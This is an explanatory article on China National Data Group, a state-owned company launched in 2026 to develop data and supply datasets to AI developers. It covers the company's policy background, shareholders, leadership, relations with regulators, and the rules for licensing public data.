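# China's National Data Group: the state-owned company set up to develop data and supply it to AI

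## The launch of the company and the policies behind it

China National Data Group Co., Ltd. (国家数据集团有限公司) is a Chinese state-owned company set up to develop data and put it to use. The central government launched it on 20 October 2026 in Xiong'an New Area, a new city in Hebei province outside Beijing. Its officials say it will offer data services, clean up and organise data for whole industries, and supply datasets to developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The group is only weeks old, so the public record covers its mandate, its owners and the policies that led to it far better than its activities.

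### The ceremony and the three roles

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang unveiled the company's plaque. He also sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small body at the top of the Communist Party. The fullest official account is 齐 (2026), *丁薛祥在河北雄安新区出席国家数据集团有限公司成立大会并调研*, written for the state news agency Xinhua. Ding said the Party leadership had decided to create the company, and that the decision mattered for seizing the opportunities of AI and for China's competitive position. He wanted the company to become a world-class data technology enterprise. He told it to improve its data services, build data infrastructure faster and work on core technologies, while balancing development against security. He also told it to establish sound corporate governance, keep to its main business and maintain Party leadership at every stage of its formation.

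Ding also asked ministries to give more support, local governments to secure the resources the company needs, and related companies to cooperate with it. In the published account, he gave no figures or deadlines and named no dataset that a ministry would have to hand over. These are significant omissions because other organizations hold most of the data the company needs.

The group has three official roles. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier attends inauguration of state-owned enterprise focused on data* (2026) describes it in English as a "national team" for data services, a leader in connecting data infrastructure, and a "strategic force" for innovation in data technology. The group gave these slogans some content when it told Xinhua, for the explainer *新华鲜报｜主业聚焦数据领域，这家新央企揭牌亮相* (2026), that it would provide affordable and secure data services, help industries put their data in order, and supply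 the AI industry with high-quality datasets and corpora (large collections of text or other material for training models). Stokols (2026), in *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese cities, matches the supply of datasets to the technology role and the services to the "national team" role. The connecting role is the vaguest of the three in the launch material.

### A company, not a regulator

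Accounts of the group often describe it as managing China's data. When news of the plan first came out, Trivium China's *National data management SOE reportedly on the way* (2025), a note from a research firm that follows Chinese policy, described a state-owned enterprise that would "manage national data resources". After the launch, Li Jin, chief researcher at the China Enterprise Research Institute, told 祝 (2026), in *新央企国家数据集团成立，要解决哪些“老大难”问题*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, that the aim was to manage data in a unified way and regulate its use.

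The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which acts as owner of state-owned companies for the State Council, China's cabinet, announced the group's creation. *国务院国资委宣布：国家数据集团成立* (刘, 2026), in Science and Technology Daily, reports that the group's main business is the development and use of data resources, and that it will work under the guidance of "relevant departments". The National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy, which some writers call the National Data Bureau, will continue to make the rules. Zhang Xianghong, a member of the national expert advisory committee on data, told several outlets that the administration designs institutions and policy while the group handles market operations. *全国一体化数据市场建设补上关键一环* (陈, 2026), also in Science and Technology Daily, describes the same split. According to *数汇未来 智启新篇！国家数据集团在雄安揭牌成立* (李 and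 李, 2026), a China National Radio report, the group promises not to take the market's place and says it wants to work alongside local state companies and private technology firms.

The division between the administration and the company is less clear than Zhang's summary suggests. 金融界's *第100家央企来了，国家数据集团成立* (2026), an article on a financial news site, recalls that the reform plan behind the administration gave it the job of coordinating the "development and use" of data resources. The same words now define the company's business. The sensible reading is that the administration coordinates and the company does the work, but this is an adviser's interpretation, and SASAC did not spell it out in its announcement. The two bodies are also linked by personnel, since the group's general manager moved there from a post as deputy head of the administration.

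### What a central state-owned enterprise is

A central state-owned enterprise (央企) answers to China's central government, unlike the thousands of companies owned by provinces and cities. SASAC exercises the state's rights as owner. These enterprises include the national telecom operators and power grid companies. The newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) reported from a SASAC press conference that central enterprises held more than 95 trillion yuan in assets at the end of 2025 and earned 2.5 trillion yuan in profit that year. At the same press conference, in January 2026, SASAC officials said they would form new central enterprises, though the newspaper did not connect that remark to data.

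The group brought SASAC's list back to 100 companies, a number that news coverage emphasized. The list had 100 until July 2026, when the oil company Sinopec absorbed China National Aviation Fuel and the total fell to 99, as 金融界 explains. The group's position on the list is probably more informative than the total. It is 28th, directly after the three telecom operators and the state satellite network company and ahead of China Electronics Corporation, so SASAC has grouped it with the communications networks.

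Before the group was set up, China had no central state-owned enterprise that dealt only in data and was not limited to one industry. Xinhua's explainer also says, too broadly, that the group filled a gap because no state-owned entity existed for the data field. In December 2024, SCMP, the Hong Kong newspaper, reported on a centrally managed company with 10 billion yuan of registered capital, set up to share logistics data among roads, railways, waterways, airlines and ports. SCMP called it China's first state-owned enterprise specialising in data integration. Provinces had data companies years before that.

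### Why Chinese policy calls data a factor of production

A factor of production is an input that an economy needs to make other things. Economists traditionally count land, labour and capital, and Chinese policy adds technology and, since 2020, data. In China, the other factors have owners, prices, and markets or administrative systems that allocate them. Classifying data as a factor gives officials a reason to create the same arrangements for it.

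The economic argument rests on two properties of data that the government named in its 2024 action plan: "increasing returns to scale and low-cost reuse" (translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Any number of users can use the same file, and it often becomes more valuable when combined with other files. In *新央企国家数据集团成立，它将干这些事*, an earlier Yicai article, 祝 (2026) repeats an example from state television that one city's traffic data, once processed, can help a navigation app predict congestion, a carmaker train its driving software, and a developer choose the site of a shopping centre. Chinese officials call this the multiplier effect of data.

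The policy has not resolved a conflict between reusing data and treating it as an asset. More people can reuse data if it is spread widely and cheaply, but treating it as an asset gives each holder a reason to guard it and charge for it. A Beijing professor of digital governance described this to Stokols as a "conundrum", asking how people can use data properly for other purposes if it becomes a tradeable asset.

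Much of the policy concerns public data. Trivium China's *Can state data make China’s AI industry more competitive?* (2025) defines this as data that government departments and institutions generate while performing public services, and says the state hopes to make it available to AI companies for training models. In China, the term commonly also covers data from utilities and other providers of public services. The National Data Group's remit covers "data resources" generally, so it also includes data held by companies.

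### From the 2020 guideline to the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 2020 guideline on market-based allocation of factors of production listed data alongside land, labour, capital and technology, a step that a 2019 Party resolution had prepared for. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, treats the guideline as decisive because it made data a strategic resource and obliged officials to work out how to value it, exchange it and use it productively. Stokols notes that SASAC also called on state-owned enterprises in 2020 to begin valuing their data assets.

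In December 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a document on basic institutions for data, usually known as the "20 articles". Calling data a factor of production had left open who may do what with it. The document addressed this by separating the rights to hold data, to process it and to sell products made from it. It also encouraged local governments to try out data exchanges, which are marketplaces for data products. The 2020 guideline had already made data the fifth factor of production, although Yicai attributes that step to the 20 articles.

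The National Data Administration opened on 25 October 2023, seven months after the government announced it. It took over duties from the office of the Party's cyberspace commission and from the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body, which now manages it. Lingua Sinica's *National Data Administration of China* describes it as a vice-ministerial agency with five internal departments. It therefore ranks below the full ministries it has to get data from. Ding attended this opening too. He called for a balance between development and security, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for improved data utilization* (2023), and did so again later in Xiong'an.

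The three-year action plan for 2024 to 2026 shifted the emphasis from data rights to data use. Fan (2025), in the China Daily report *Integrated data mkt high on agenda*, writes that the plan covers 12 fields and aims to make data part of their ordinary work and to create new products and businesses from it. Fan adds that by May 2025 the administration was also drafting policy for a single national data market.

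In August 2025 the State Council set out AI Plus, its programme to spread AI through industry, services and government. A report from 北京大学 (Peking University) quotes the aim of integrating AI broadly and deeply with every sector of the economy and society. The programme created demand for specialised data, since a model meant for a factory or a hospital has to be trained on equipment logs or medical scans. Different organisations hold this data, and its dispersal, already an old complaint, now hindered a national programme.

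In a smaller step that November, the administration and SASAC started a pilot to get more use out of state-owned companies' data, in fields from energy and mining to satellite imaging. Chen Ronghui, then a deputy head of the administration and now the group's general manager, said the effort should benefit more than 100,000 small and medium-sized firms by 2027 (郑, 2025). The pilot looks like preparation for the group, since it involved the same two agencies and some of the same people, although no official has described it that way.

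The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) made an "open, shared and secure" national data market a formal goal. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that the Central Committee and the State Council repeated the goal in guidelines issued in October 2026, the month of the launch. Earlier documents had mostly set up rules, agencies and local trials, while the plan's goal is national in scale. Commentary around the launch presents the group as the body that will carry it out.

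### The early press report

The newspaper Economic Observer reported the plan for the company on Thursday 13 February 2025, twenty months before the launch. Reuters' *China plans to set up National Data Group state media reports* attributes the story to the newspaper, which cited a source close to SASAC, and gives the publication day only as "Thursday". The full date is inferred from Trivium China's note of Friday 14 February 2025, which also refers to Thursday, and Chinascope's *CBN*, a summary of a Yicai item on the same news, which gives 13 February.

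The newspaper got the essentials right, including the company's name, its central ownership and SASAC's leadership of the preparations. It described the mission as integrating, operating and developing national-level data resources and moving them across industries and regions. Zhang described the group in nearly the same words in October 2026. The source had insisted that the company would explore commercial ways of operating data and not simply accumulate resources, a point officials still make.

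The 2025 account listed energy, transport, finance, health care and manufacturing as the sectors the company would cover, but the launch announcements contain no such list. The group's corporate shareholders are telecom operators and power grids, so it has an obvious route to energy data but a much less obvious one to data from banks or hospitals. The role of AI also changed. China Policy's *a new SOE* describes AI, along with blockchain and cloud computing, as a tool for keeping data secure while it circulates. By October 2026 the AI industry had become a customer, and serving it was one of the company's stated purposes. AI Plus, which came between the two dates, is the most likely explanation.

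### The reasons officials give

Xinhua's explainer lists the problems the group is supposed to solve: data is scattered among departments, industries and fields, with barriers between them; processing it is expensive; and there are still too few good datasets.

A company that wants to train a model on hospital scans from several provinces has to approach each holder separately, reconcile their different formats, and pay people to clean and label the data. The next company that wants the same data has to pay for all of this again. 长安街知事's *新央企成立，有何深意* (2026), a commentary by two writers at a Beijing university, argues that a single firm can rarely afford this work and a single province can rarely complete it, but a national company could do it once and share the result with many users. The commentary compares provincial data companies to regional power grids that are not yet connected by a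 main grid.

According to China Policy's summary of a 2025 Economic Observer report, one provincial data company struggled to merge records from different government departments because the formats did not match and no one was sure who owned which records. A bigger budget helps with the formats but does much less to settle ownership.

Trivium China made a similar assessment at the time. It said a large central company could bear the cost of standardising data and would have enough influence to get others to adhere to common prices, but state-owned enterprises are not known for using data inventively, and data may not suit central management as oil does. According to Stokols, private firms have been slow to offer data through official marketplaces because they gain little by it and fear attracting regulators' attention or losing trade secrets. If he is right, high processing costs only partly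 explain why good data is scarce, and a company that lowers them will still have to give data holders a reason to share.

Official statements usually contrast these shortages with the large amount of data China produces. The figures come from an annual national survey that the National Data Administration runs with other agencies. 刘 (2026) reports in *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* that China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025, up 27.28 percent from the year before and about 27.44 percent of the world total. A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes. These figures are estimates from a sample. The previous edition, 全国数据资源统计调查工作组's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, was based on about 14,400 valid responses.

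The total is a poor guide to how much of this data anyone can use, because most of it disappears almost at once. All the data stored in China, including material from earlier years, came to 2.53 zettabytes, less than 5 percent of a single year's output. A camera that films an empty road all night adds to production even if nobody keeps the recording. Software and AI systems also generate a growing share of the data. Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026) puts their output at 26.92 zettabytes, just over half of the total and for the first time more than that of connected devices such as sensors.

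Training and running AI models took 199.48 exabytes of data in 2025, or about 0.4 percent of the volume produced (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte). The survey counted more than 110,000 "high-quality datasets", the Chinese policy term for data that someone has collected, cleaned and labelled for training or testing a model. Together they held about 908 petabytes, equal to roughly one part in 57,000 of a year's production.

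| Measure, China, 2025 | Amount | Relative to data produced that year |
|---|---|---|
| Data produced | 52.26 zettabytes | 100% |
| Data in storage | 2.53 zettabytes | 4.8% |
| Data used to train and run AI | 199.48 exabytes | 0.4% |
| High-quality datasets | about 908 petabytes | 0.002% |

The ratios are only a rough guide, since they compare a stock of files with a year's flow, and not every sensor reading is worth labeling. The dataset collection also grew by 143 percent in volume in 2025, and the commentary in 长安街知事 gives a count of 126,000 by August 2026. Even so, 人民日报's *新央企如何加快释放数据要素价值* (2026), a People's Daily article published six days after the launch, lists the shortage of high-quality data as a main constraint on training large models. In the same article, Zheng Lei, who directs a digital governance laboratory at Fudan University, says some public data is already open but hard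 to use, with poor quality and incomplete rules for access.

Companies accounted for about 90 percent of the growth in data production in 2025, and the government does not hold most of the new data. Ministries can open their own files if the State Council tells them to, but the National Data Group will have to negotiate for the larger and faster-growing part with the firms that own the machines that produce it.

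## Who owns, funds and runs the company

China's three national telecom operators and its two big power grid companies together own 70 percent of the National Data Group, which is likely to want data from all five. SASAC and the state-owned developer of Xiong'an own the rest.

### The shareholders

The registered capital is 30 billion yuan, a little over 4 billion US dollars. The stakes below come from 钛媒体's *国家数据集团有限公司已完成工商登记，注册资本300亿元*, a news item of 27 October 2026 based on Tianyancha, a commercial service that republishes entries from China's company register. Stokols reports the same stakes.

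| Shareholder | Stake | Subscribed capital |
|---|---|---|
| SASAC | 20% | 6 billion yuan |
| China Telecom | 15% | 4.5 billion yuan |
| China Unicom | 15% | 4.5 billion yuan |
| China Mobile | 15% | 4.5 billion yuan |
| State Grid | 12.5% | 3.75 billion yuan |
| China Southern Power Grid | 12.5% | 3.75 billion yuan |
| China Xiong'an Group | 10% | 3 billion yuan |
| Total | 100% | 30 billion yuan |

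The group's website and the register name two of the seven founders differently. The website lists the State Council and the administrative committee of Xiong'an New Area, according to the Securities Times article *新央企落地雄安！国家数据集团官网已上线* (2026), while the register lists SASAC and China Xiong'an Group. The first difference is explained by SASAC's notice of 20 October, as reported in Caixin's *国家数据集团成立 计划推进数据资源开发利用* (2026), because the State Council is the owner in principle and SASAC holds the shares on its behalf. China Xiong'an Group, which builds and invests in the new city, presumably holds its shares for the committee in the same way, although no official text confirms this.

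The register also dates the company to September 2026, a month before its public launch ceremony on 20 October, which had no legal effect. Officials have not explained the gap, but it is probably routine. A Chinese company legally exists from the day it receives its licence, and it needs that licence before it can rent an office or employ anyone.

### What 30 billion yuan means

The register lists each shareholder's sum as subscribed (认缴), or promised. Reports of the registration do not include the amount paid so far or the due date for the rest. China's revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, gives shareholders of a limited liability company at most five years from its founding to pay in full, unless the State Council sets other terms. Under that rule, the shareholders would have until September 2031.

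The register lists every contribution in yuan, and no source mentions data as part of the founders' capital. Commentators expect the owners to bring data in some form, but this is a forecast about cooperation. China National Radio writes that the ownership structure combines Xiong'an's test sites, the operators' networks, energy data and computing power on one platform. Wang Chunhui, a professor at Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications, describes the shareholding in the Southern Metropolis Daily interview *国家数据集团挂牌成立，有何深意？* (2026) as an institutional foundation that draws on the infrastructure and large data holdings of the telecom and energy industries. China Mobile's 15 percent stake does not oblige it to share data, and any transfer would need a separate agreement and have to respect its customers' privacy.

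The sum is large for a Chinese data company. The logistics data company that the central government set up in December 2024 started with 10 billion yuan, a third as much. Its ownership is diversified, with strategic investors such as China Merchants Group and Shanghai Data Group, according to China Daily (2024). Yicai puts the registered capital of Shanghai's provincial data company at 5 billion yuan and Fujian's at 10 billion.

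The group's registered capital is small compared with its owners' resources. It equals about 1.2 percent of the profit that central state-owned enterprises earned in 2025. Registered capital is a poor guide to spending, since a company can also borrow money or leave some of its capital unused.

Wang expects the group, unlike an ordinary internet platform, to put its strategic role ahead of short-term profit, so its owners may have to wait for a return. China National Radio says the group's business model is based on organising other organisations' data and providing services connected with AI Plus. The group has not published a price list or a revenue target for either.

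### Control without a majority

No shareholder has a majority. SASAC has the largest stake, at 20 percent. The three telecom operators together hold 45 percent and could outvote the other shareholders with the support of one grid company. The Company Law requires two-thirds of the votes to change the articles of association or the capital. SASAC and the three operators have 65 percent, just short of that threshold, while the three operators and the two grid companies could reach it without SASAC.

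These votes exist because of the company's legal form. Chinese texts call the group a 国有全资公司, a company with several shareholders, all belonging to the state. A 国有独资公司, by contrast, has a single state owner and no shareholders' meeting. English reports tend to translate both terms as "wholly state-owned".

The five companies are very unlikely to oppose SASAC, however, because it supervises all of them. Together, SASAC and these companies hold 90 percent of the shares. Xiong'an holds the other 10 percent, which gives it a say but is too small a stake to block any decision.

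The power to appoint the group's top executives probably matters more than shareholders' votes. The group's website describes it as an important state-owned backbone enterprise directly managed by the centre (中央直接管理的国有重要骨干企业). In China this phrase refers to companies whose top executives the Party leadership chooses itself. So although SASAC holds the largest stake in the group, it does not have the final say over who chairs it.

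The owners may not want the same thing. In a study of centrally controlled enterprise groups, Brandt, Dai and Zhang (2024) treat a group's organisation as the product of several interests, including those of the Party, SASAC, senior managers and minority investors. The telecom operators have the most complicated position in the National Data Group because they are owners, are likely to supply it with data, and already sell some of the services it may offer. China Telecom, for example, has its own cloud business. An operator would gain if the group bought its data and computing power at a good price, but would lose if the group took its customers.

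### The seven leaders

The group published the names of seven leaders at its launch. C114's *国家数据集团领导班子成员一览* (2026), from a telecom news site, sets out their careers.

| Name | Post in the group | Earlier posts |
|---|---|---|
| Jian Qin (简勤) | Chairman and Party secretary | General manager of China Unicom; before that, senior posts at China Post and China Mobile |
| Chen Ronghui (陈荣辉) | General manager, director and deputy Party secretary | Deputy head of the National Data Administration; general manager of Fujian's data company |
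| Cheng Jianjun (程建军) | Director and deputy Party secretary | Deputy general manager of China Mobile; head of the industry ministry's radio bureau |
| Wang Dayu (王大宇) | Head of the resident discipline inspection team | None given |
| Chen Haibo (陈海波) | Deputy general manager | Head of China Unicom's Beijing branch |
| Hu Xiao (胡啸) | Deputy general manager | Head of the data bureau at the national internet regulator |
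| Luo Laifeng (罗来峰) | Chief accountant | China Telecom's payments subsidiary, then its strategy and personnel departments |

The team includes two former executives from China Unicom and one from each of the other two telecom operators. It has none from the power grids, which hold a quarter of the shares. The team will decide what goes into training datasets, but its members have mostly run networks or written rules, and their published careers include no posts at AI developers.

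Jian is a career telecom manager. He was born in 1966, holds a doctorate in economics and started out at the telecom bureau in Nanchang. He ran China Mobile's businesses in Jiangxi, Sichuan and Guangdong before joining its national management. He then spent less than a year at China Post before becoming general manager of China Unicom in March 2024. C114 reports that he was responsible for computing networks, industrial internet services and digital infrastructure there. This experience suits the group's task of connecting data infrastructure, but it less obviously prepares him to persuade hospitals and banks to share their records.

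Chen Ronghui's experience is closer to that job, as he has regulated and sold data for Fujian province and helped to make national policy on it. According to 长安街知事's *新央企董事长、总经理亮相* (2026), he held posts at Fujian's planning commission, in its digital programme and at its big data bureau, then became general manager of the provincial data company. In December 2023 he moved to Beijing as deputy head of the National Data Administration, two months after it opened. Two of his new colleagues also worked in Fujian, Cheng as head of the province's telecom regulator and Chen Haibo as a deputy head of China Unicom there.

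Hu Xiao's former bureau belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which enforces much of the country's law on data security and personal information. According to C114, he has experience with those rules and with designing secure data circulation. When a ministry or company refuses to share data for fear of breaking the law, Hu should be able to judge whether the fear is justified and design the transaction so that his old agency will accept it.

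### The Party group, the board and the inspector

Three bodies with overlapping membership govern the company at headquarters. All seven leaders belong to the Party group (党组), the committee through which the Communist Party directs a central enterprise. The Party group sets the company's direction and discusses major decisions before they go to the board. Jian leads both the Party group and the board, as is usual in these companies.

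The board of directors takes the formal decisions that company law assigns to it, such as approving investment plans and appointing managers. The list of leaders on the company's website names only Jian, Chen Ronghui and Cheng as directors. Outside directors selected by SASAC normally make up most of a central enterprise's board, but the list names none. Their identities will matter because a board made up mostly of people from the telecom operators would be badly placed to judge a contract with one of those operators.

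The Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection and the National Supervisory Commission, the two national anti-corruption bodies, have stationed a team inside the company, led by Wang Dayu. C114 lists his duties as discipline, political supervision, clean conduct, inspections and risk monitoring. The team answers to the commissions, so the company's chairman cannot simply tell it to drop a case.

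Such teams have real powers. In October 2026, the Securities Times reported that the team at China Unicom was investigating the former head of the operator's Jiangsu branch for suspected serious violations. Data often has no market price, so a company that buys and sells it has plenty of room for favours. But discipline inspectors look for corruption and disloyalty, and it is largely outside their job to check whether the group treats a private competitor fairly.

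### The regulator and the company

Formally, the National Data Administration makes policy and the group does business. The adviser Zhang Xianghong described this division at the launch and also expects other companies to face lower barriers to accessing valuable data, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026).

The two bodies held a working meeting in Beijing on 18 November 2026, four weeks after the launch. According to Yicai's very short account, *国家数据局与国家数据集团举行工作会谈* (2026), the group was required (要求) to concentrate on its main business and expand its work in developing data resources, data technology and data infrastructure. It was also required to build up its capabilities quickly and play a "key role" (关键作用). The account lists no requirements for the administration and records no promises by it. It also mentions no deadline or safeguards against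 favouritism.

SASAC owns the company and the Party leadership appoints its top executives. The administration has neither power, so it is not quite the superior that the wording suggests. By custom, the chairman of a backbone central enterprise holds vice-ministerial rank, the same rank that Lingua Sinica gives for the administration. The administration can therefore guide the company but may find it difficult to discipline.

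There are good reasons to put someone like Chen Ronghui in charge. Data policy has often developed faster than practice, and a manager who has tried to sell a province's data knows where the rules fail and knows the officials who can change them. Wang Chunhui argues that Jian's commercial experience and Chen's knowledge of policy complement each other, which seems right but incomplete.

The administration could write rules that favour the group. By early 2025 it had introduced more than 20 policy initiatives to standardise how data is registered, traded and priced, according to China Policy. The group will operate under such rules, alongside provincial data companies and private firms whose managers have no former colleagues at the administration. A technical standard that matches the group's systems could shut out a rival even if nobody broke the law.

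China's civil service law makes senior officials who resign or retire wait three years before joining a business directly connected with their former work. Chen did not resign or retire but was transferred from one state post to another. Stokols points out that the administration's first head, Liu Liehong, moved in the other direction, joining it from China Unicom, where Jian had also worked.

Chen's old friendships are probably a smaller problem than the administration's own interest in the group's success. The administration wants a national data market, and the group is the main company the state has created to build one, so the administration would have a reason to help it even if a stranger ran it. Trivium China saw an advantage in a company big enough to "enforce" standard prices and regulations, but enforcement is normally a regulator's job. If a state company does it, its competitors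 need a separate body to hear their complaints.

Hu Xiao's case may be more delicate. The National Data Administration exists largely to promote the use of data, so its job involves some sympathy for the group, but the internet regulator must be willing to stop illegal uses of data. There is no evidence that either agency has favoured the group, though the group has had little time to do anything they could favour. The first useful test of favouritism will be whether provincial and private companies get the same access to data as the group, on the same terms.

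### What the company may do

According to 钛媒体, the group's registered business scope includes big data services, data processing, the development of AI application software and public data platforms for AI. A business scope lists what a company may do, but Chinese companies often register more activities than they carry out, so it is weak evidence of the group's plans.

The mention of AI software still matters because the group has promised not to take the market's place. If it wrote AI applications as well as supplying datasets, it would compete with some of the AI developers it supplied, and they might hesitate to tell it what data they need. The November instruction to concentrate on the main business suggests the narrower role of supplying datasets, though that business includes the "use" of data, which could cover software.

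### Why the company is in Xiong'an

The group's registered address is in the Xiong'an section of Hebei's free trade zone. Xinhua gives two official reasons for the choice. Xiong'an exists to take over functions that do not need to be in Beijing, and officials hope that a central enterprise's headquarters will attract suppliers and research. Xinhua also calls the city a testing ground where the group can try out new rules for moving data between regions and departments.

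The first reason would probably have been enough to put the company in Xiong'an. China Daily's *Central SOEs start to move to Xiong'an* (2021) reports that the state satellite network company and the chemicals group Sinochem had already registered there. A central mineral resources company followed in 2022 with 20 billion yuan of capital, according to China Daily (2022). An iron ore business has no special need to be in a digital city. Stokols notes that many recently created state companies have their headquarters in Xiong'an, a project that Xi Jinping has personally championed.

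The data argument does have some substance, because planners designed Xiong'an's digital systems together with its streets and buildings. The group therefore does not have to fit sensors to an old city or join up decades of incompatible databases. China National Radio reports that the city's computing centre has gathered more than 40 billion records. The city has over 1.08 million sensing devices and more than 500 kilometres of "digital roads" with such equipment built in. The group says it wants to make the city a national model for authorised operation, in which a government licenses a company to process public data and sell the results.

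Forty billion records is less than it sounds, because those devices would produce that many in about 26 days if each sent one reading a minute. The figure also doesn't show what the records contain, and street light logs are of little use for training a medical model. The city is also new, so few of its residents have long medical or tax records there.

Xiong'an is therefore better suited to testing procedures than to supplying data in bulk. The group could use it to check whether a licence works, or whether two departments can combine their files safely. Success there would prove little about Shanghai or Guangdong, where the files are older and existing data companies have an interest in keeping control of them. The expected cluster of businesses is also at an early stage. China National Radio's example is a data storage company in the city's science park whose general manager hopes to work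 with the group on medical and public data.

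## How government data is licensed and priced

The National Data Group needs a licence from a ministry before it can take the ministry's data and sell products based on it. This system is called authorised operation, and the government caps the prices the company can charge. The system is based on a 2022 decision by Chinese leaders to divide up the rights over data without settling who owns it.

### Three rights and no owner

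The kind of ownership that applies to a field or a machine, where the owner can keep everyone else out, fits data badly. A hospital scan shows a patient's body, the hospital made it, the public insurer may have paid for it, and the scanner's manufacturer may have kept a copy for maintenance. All of them have some claim to the scan, and none of them loses it when another copies it. A law that made one of them the owner would have to override the others' claims.

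The "20 articles" of December 2022 got round this with three separate rights. The trial guidelines on registering data property rights, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）*, define them as follows:

- The right to hold data (持有权) lets someone keep lawfully acquired data, or have another party keep it for them.
- The right to use data (使用权) covers processing, combining and analysing it, either to improve one's own business or to make new data.
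- The right to operate data commercially (经营权) covers supplying it to others, paid or unpaid. The holder of this right can transfer the data, license it, contribute it as capital or pledge it as security.

The commercial right has broadened since 2022. According to 祝, the 20 articles applied it to "data products", whereas the guidelines apply it to data in general.

One party can have all three rights or just one, and several parties can have the same right over the same data. A hospital can therefore keep its scans and license several companies to use them. According to the commentary in 长安街知事, this should make more data available, because holders get paid without giving anything up.

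Ownership still matters when the parties' interests conflict. If two companies can both sell the same dataset, each can undercut the other, and a bank that lends against the dataset will want to know how many others can sell it. The three rights also don't define what the patient is entitled to, which falls under personal-information law.

### What registration adds

The guidelines let data holders apply voluntarily for a certificate. An approved registrar checks the description of the data, where it came from and which rights the applicant has. The registrar then normally publishes the application for five working days so that others can object. A certificate generally lasts up to five years. Companies that act as registrars need at least 100 million yuan of paid-in capital and may not act as registrars for their own data.

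Much of the guidelines' value lies in the answers they give for common situations:

| Situation | Hold | Use | Operate commercially |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company collects data lawfully in its own business | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company gathers public web data with software | Yes | Yes | Only for products that do not substantially replace the source's own |
| Several companies merge data and their contract does not settle the rights | Yes, each | Yes, each | Only if the others agree |
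| A contractor processes data for a client | No, unless agreed | No, unless agreed | No, unless agreed |
| A government body collects data in its official work | Not registrable | Not registrable | Not registrable |
| A licensed company makes a product from government data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A certificate can serve as evidence in a sale, a loan application, a company's accounts or a lawsuit. It is not a final title, because someone who disputes it can go to arbitration or court. Its more modest practical benefit is that a buyer can rely on one check of the data's origin, and the guidelines bar data-trading services from repeating the check and charging for it again without good reason.

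The exclusion of government records from registration matters most for the National Data Group. If the transport ministry licensed its road data to the group, the group could register a congestion index made from the data but not the records themselves, and the guidelines would not stop the ministry from licensing the same records to a competitor. The group's power grid shareholders are in a better position because utilities that supply water, gas, heat, electricity or public transport can generally register the data their services produce. State Grid could therefore have certificates for its meter readings before the group has anything to register.

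### From a government file to a licence

The Party and State Council's 2024 policy, *关于加快公共数据资源开发利用的意见*, lists three ways to make government data available beyond the office that collected it: sharing between departments, free release to the public, and authorised operation. In January 2025 the National Data Administration and the planning commission added detailed rules on registration, licensing and pricing. The registration rules are interim and the licensing rules are on trial, while the pricing notice has neither label. All three were still the framework in August 2026, when Chen Ronghui, then deputy head of the administration, described how it was helping provinces and ministries apply them.

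*公共数据资源授权运营实施规范（试行）* (2025) sets the licensing rules and is in force for five years from 1 March 2025. National ministries and local governments at county level or above can license the data they "hold", a term that again leaves open who owns the data.

A public body first catalogues its data, and it must register whatever it intends to license. The interim measures on registration, *公共数据资源登记管理暂行办法* (2025), encourage it to register the rest. If some of the data came from another department or region through government sharing, the body needs that source's consent. This could slow a national company considerably, because a ministry whose database contains files shared by thirty provinces may have to ask all thirty before it can license the whole database.

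The data office then drafts a plan or guides the licensing body in drafting one. The plan has to cover the data's quality and how often it is updated, the likely demand, the products on offer, the qualifications an operator needs, how income will be divided and how the arrangement will end. The local government or the ministry's leadership meeting has to approve the plan, so no single official can license the data alone.

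The rules let a government license all the data it has chosen to release as a package (整体授权), data from one field such as transport (分领域授权), or data for one specific purpose such as checking loan applicants (依场景授权). Jiangxi province combines the first two. According to 南昌日报's *7月4日正式落地 江西首批440项公共数据可授权运营* (2026), the province approved a package of 440 data items from finance, policing, housing and other fields, plus a separate licence for 35 transport items. Health and medical insurance data are to follow.

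The licensor must choose the operator by open tender, invited tender, negotiation or another fair and competitive method. Their agreement can last at most five years "in principle". It must specify who owns the equipment and the products, what the operator must publish, and what happens if either side breaks the terms.

Chinese lawyers have argued over the legal category of authorised operation, for which "licence" is a convenient English word. The paper *公共数据授权运营中的权责分配* argues that it is a two-sided administrative agreement rather than a permit the government grants on its own. On that view, the government can supervise the operator and penalise breaches, but it must also keep supplying the data. The operator can claim compensation if the government changes or cancels the deal, which would matter a great deal to a company that has spent millions cleaning a ministry's files.

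### What the operator sells and what it may not do

The licensor controls the environment in which the operator works and can trace each use of the data. In Jiangsu, for example, outside companies use dedicated terminals at a site that the province's data company runs, according to the Beijing News (新京报) analysis *地方数据国企如何走出“省界”？* (2026). They can see what fields a dataset contains and look at samples with identifying details removed. About 80 companies had moved in and developed 242 products using data from 20 organisations.

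Only products, such as credit scores, statistical reports or trained models, should leave the site. Officials often describe this as a rule that raw data never leaves, but the trial rules are a little less strict, requiring licensors to "strictly control" the direct entry of unpublished raw data into the market. A product can also be close to raw data. Hunan's price list, for instance, covers the delivery of standardised datasets as well as answers to single queries. A cleaned table with a million rows is legally a product, but it is much closer to the original file than a credit score is.

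An operator may not use data beyond the scope of its licence or use its position to shut out competitors. It also may not take part, directly or indirectly, in further developing products it has delivered under the licence. The rules reserve that work for other companies, which can combine the products with their own data.

Under this last ban, if the National Data Group won a licence for transport data and sold a cleaned dataset of traffic flows, it could not turn that dataset into a route-planning service, even though its registered business scope includes AI software. But the ban covers only products delivered within an operator's own licence, so on a plain reading the group could still build on a dataset it bought from Jiangsu's operator.

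Licensors must publish whom they have licensed, for which data and for how long. Operators must publish their products and report regularly on how the data is used. Compliance appears to require some pressure. In August 2026 Chen said the National Data Administration would step up supervision of these disclosures, according to Yicai's *国家数据局：推动各地区各部门规范开展公共数据授权运营* (2026).

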